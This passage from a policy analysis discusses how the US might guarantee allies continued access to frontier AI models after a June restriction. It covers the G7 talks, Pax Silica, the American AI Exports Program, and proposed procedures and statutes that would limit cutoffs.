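Allied leaders raised the idea of guaranteed access within days of the shutdown. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Évian on 15 June, several delegations spoke to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models. Diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). If France were the partner, its government could decide which hospitals and agencies needed a model, whereas a scheme based on companies would have Washington choosing among French firms.

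Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the formula a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The leaders did not turn it into a commitment. They agreed to share data and evaluation methods and to have the G7's cyber expert group exchange information (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. In October, Reiners wrote that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the summit. This is true of the informal controls on new releases, but Lutnick had lifted the formal ones.

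The EU tried again when it joined Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel had signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The State Department said then that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to pressure a country. Europeans raise a similar concern about American models.

France at first objected to the EU's membership. It relented after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines, Reiners reports. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington in late June to sign. His main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced chips and models, which he did not get. While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, Viola warned that such limits could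 harden Europe's position (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). When *The National* asked whether the controls contradicted the alliance, the State Department said that American dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco that widened the alliance's aims, calling for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and the theft or smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had objected to vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate. The Commission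 was not among the first signatories, although the Italian press expected it to join soon. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* notes that the declaration is not binding and gives Europe no assured share of chips, data centres or models.

### What Washington has promised elsewhere

The United Arab Emirates has come closer to a guarantee than any European country. In 2024 Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed on rules for handling American AI technology. The American and Emirati governments later formed a partnership on similar terms, with audits and joint oversight. In return for the Emirates' compliance, the Trump administration promised continued access to American chips, and in spring 2026 officials called the promise "ironclad", according to Chavez.

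The promise covers chips, but the June order closed Fable 5 to Emiratis along with everyone else. A few weeks later Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in such decisions instead of having controls imposed on them. Stopping chip deliveries is one of the slowest ways to cut a country off, so the promise covers one of the least urgent parts of the Emirates' dependence.

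The American AI Exports Program could carry broader terms. The Trump administration announced it in 2025 to help groups of American-led companies sell complete AI packages abroad, from chips to applications. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, and the models must in principle come from American-controlled companies. A foreign "national champion" could supply the model in its own country by special exemption, so Mistral might provide one for a package sold in France. Packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. By the deadline, 78 groups had applied. Selected groups can get financing, preferential export licences and diplomatic help.

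Chavez proposes using a few European projects in this programme as a pilot. Washington would write limits on its own powers into each deal, and the companies would have to let customers hold their own encryption keys, provide continuity plans and give customers a way to leave. He hopes this would help American providers qualify for the higher levels of the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. If they still could not qualify, he argues, the levels would be industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty.

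This last step goes too far. The draft Act admits foreign-controlled providers at level 3 only if their home country has no means of making them disrupt a service. A country that promises to use such a power only in rare cases still has the power, so the Commission could refuse in good faith to admit its providers. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, also warns that Washington could use the programme as a bargaining chip, for example by making access to restricted technology conditional on buying American products at every layer.

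Washington has accepted formal limits at Europe's request before. In 2006 *The New York Times* revealed that the US Treasury was collecting European data from SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries payment messages between banks. Allied governments then obtained European oversight of each request, limits on use of the data and a right of redress. Chavez treats this as evidence that Washington can bind itself.

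SWIFT is an encouraging precedent, but that dispute was over American access to a European company's data, which European governments could withhold. With a closed American model, the United States already controls what Europe wants. The GPS commitment is a closer parallel to the kill switch, but the United States made it when rival systems were already on the way.

### Rules for using the switch

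Chavez would let Washington keep the kill switch but limit its use against allies that meet security commitments of their own. The protection would cover only systems whose loss would harm the public, such as health care. Washington could still cut off such an ally for a short list of reasons, including evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. It would normally have to name its legal authority, give notice and let the ally fix the problem. Under existing rules, it can revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice".

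Lesser steps, such as slower service or a supervised handover, would come before a full cutoff, and essential public services would keep running even during a cutoff. Narrowly defined emergencies would follow a faster track.

Most of these reasons concern something that an ally or its users might do, but the June order responded to a weakness in an American product. Chavez has a separate rule for restrictions on a whole model, which requires the government to justify their breadth and choose the narrowest form that works. Lutnick would presumably have called the situation on 12 June an emergency, so the protection depends on who can overrule that judgment.

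Rasser wants Congress to give that job to a new agency built on CAISI, with fixed terms for its leaders. It would review powerful models for 30 days before release and could check an urgent claim within 72 hours. After that it could issue a temporary order, but it would have to publish a reasoned decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the government missed a deadline, and courts could review it. The remedy would depend on the finding:

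| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A repair, with monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Narrower access, conditions and more logging |
| Dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions while the developer fixes them |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review and referral to other agencies |

His deadlines would allow a temporary restriction of about a month, longer than the 18 days in June. The hospital in Lyon would gain from the table because, if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the remedy would have been a repair and the hospital would have kept its model.

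Rasser anticipates the objection that nobody can judge a frontier model in 72 hours. He says the agency would only check one specific claim against tests it had already run, and that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations. But CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

Maldonado would handle a jailbreak the way the software industry handles security flaws. The government would tell the developer in confidence, allow a fixed time for a repair and escalate only if the repair failed. She wants Congress to require written notice, a chance to respond and an appeal. She notes that the administration could adopt similar procedures on its own, but a later administration could drop them. She accepts that any such power would work fully only on closed models.

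Rasser's and Maldonado's procedures mainly protect developers, and a foreign hospital would benefit indirectly. They would also work better in a safety scare than against a deliberate attempt to pressure an ally. A president seeking a concession from France could bypass the new agency and use sanctions law, unless Congress limited that too. Chavez's rules address this danger because they cover sanctions as well as export controls and give rights to the ally itself.

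The remaining proposals are less specific about procedure. Reiners urges Washington to guarantee access because fear of a cutoff undermines its hope of keeping allies on American technology. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over frontier AI before they lead to cutoffs. Such a group could have warned Europeans in June, but it could not have overruled Lutnick.

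### How easily each guarantee comes undone

| Form of guarantee | Nearest example | Who can undo it | What an ally could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | "Ironclad" assurance to the Emirates on chips | The administration, by changing its mind | Complain publicly and look for other suppliers |
| Contract with a provider | Microsoft's pledge to contest a suspension in court | Washington, with an order that overrides the contract | Very little, because the provider has to obey |
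| Executive agreement | Agreements with Britain and Australia on data requests | The president, usually after giving notice | Withdraw its own side of the bargain |
| Statute | None that limits cutoffs of allies | Congress, normally with the president's agreement | Hope that the developer or a customer sues |

Washington could easily break its assurance to the Emirates, but Chavez thinks that doing so without a good reason would hurt the United States, because officials gave the assurance publicly and repeatedly. The harm would be to the country's reputation, however, and an official who fears a cyberattack that evening may not give it much weight.

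Contracts with the US government, the form Chavez's pilot would take, would be a little stronger than contracts with companies. A customer might win compensation if Washington broke one. But American courts are reluctant to read a contract as giving up the government's power to make and enforce law, so the customer would probably not get the service back.

An executive agreement is a deal the president makes with another government without a treaty vote in the Senate. It usually works well while both sides want it. The EU's current arrangement for sending personal data to the United States has a similar weakness, because its American safeguards rest on an executive order that Joe Biden signed and any later president could revoke. The EU General Court upheld the arrangement in 2025 against a challenge by the French MP Philippe Latombe, whose appeal is pending.

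The laws that allow a cutoff stay in force until Congress changes them, but a president can cancel a policy of restraint in a day. Chavez calls this "permanent power, temporary restraint", and therefore wants the limits written into a statute after the export programme has tested them.

A statute would bind the president, but Donald Trump could veto a bill that limited his powers, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress. The House's bill on remote access would instead widen the Commerce Department's power. The best allies can hope for soon may be the narrower Senate version, which would exempt them but leave the older laws unchanged.

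Even a good statute would need someone to enforce it quickly. In June the government's legal case was weak, yet Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling. Rasser's proposal that orders lapse automatically is the most useful idea because it puts the burden of acting on the government. A developer would still have to be confident that an order had lapsed before restoring service, since it could be prosecuted if it were wrong.

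The GPS commitment was stronger than any of these because it changed the satellites themselves. For AI, the equivalent would be a copy of the model's weights on machines the ally controls. Developers guard their weights closely and would have little reason to agree unless the model was a few generations old. An older closed model might still be able to write discharge letters, but the ally could already use open-weight models for much the same work.

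### What a guarantee would cost

The United States would give up some leverage in negotiations and some speed in a crisis, though Chavez's emergency track would preserve most of the speed. The leverage is harder to value, but a government that wants to keep its options open will hesitate to give up even an unused threat. In return, the United States might keep customers. In the version of his article that CNAS (2026) published, Chavez argues that an assurance is most valuable now, while the EU is still writing its rules and most of the big investments are only planned.

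To obtain guaranteed access, allies would mainly have to accept conditions. The Emirates accepted audits and limits on cooperation with China, and Europeans could expect similar requests. France's reservations about Pax Silica suggest that some of these would be unwelcome. Dada instead proposes that Europe make itself the best place for American companies to build data centres in return for robust access agreements. She also wants countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to bargain together, because technological progress could make any one country's contribution redundant.

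American-owned data centres in Europe would still stop serving users if their owners obeyed a US order to cut off access. But a long cutoff would cost those owners more, because billions of dollars of machines would stand idle. Caffarra's objection to offering energy and permits in exchange for access also applies to these data centres, because Europe would provide both at the start and the United States could withdraw access later.

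A guarantee could also weaken an ally's reasons for keeping a backup. In the invented example of a six-month loss of all American models and cloud services, preparation cost €500 million a year and reduced the damage by €16.7 billion. If the chance of such a cutoff is 4% a year, preparation prevents an average of €668 million in damage a year, which is more than it costs. If a guarantee cuts the chance to 2%, the average falls to €334 million, and a finance minister could reasonably cancel the programme. But if a cutoff then happened despite the guarantee, the country would have saved €500 million a year and would suffer €16.7 billion more in damage.
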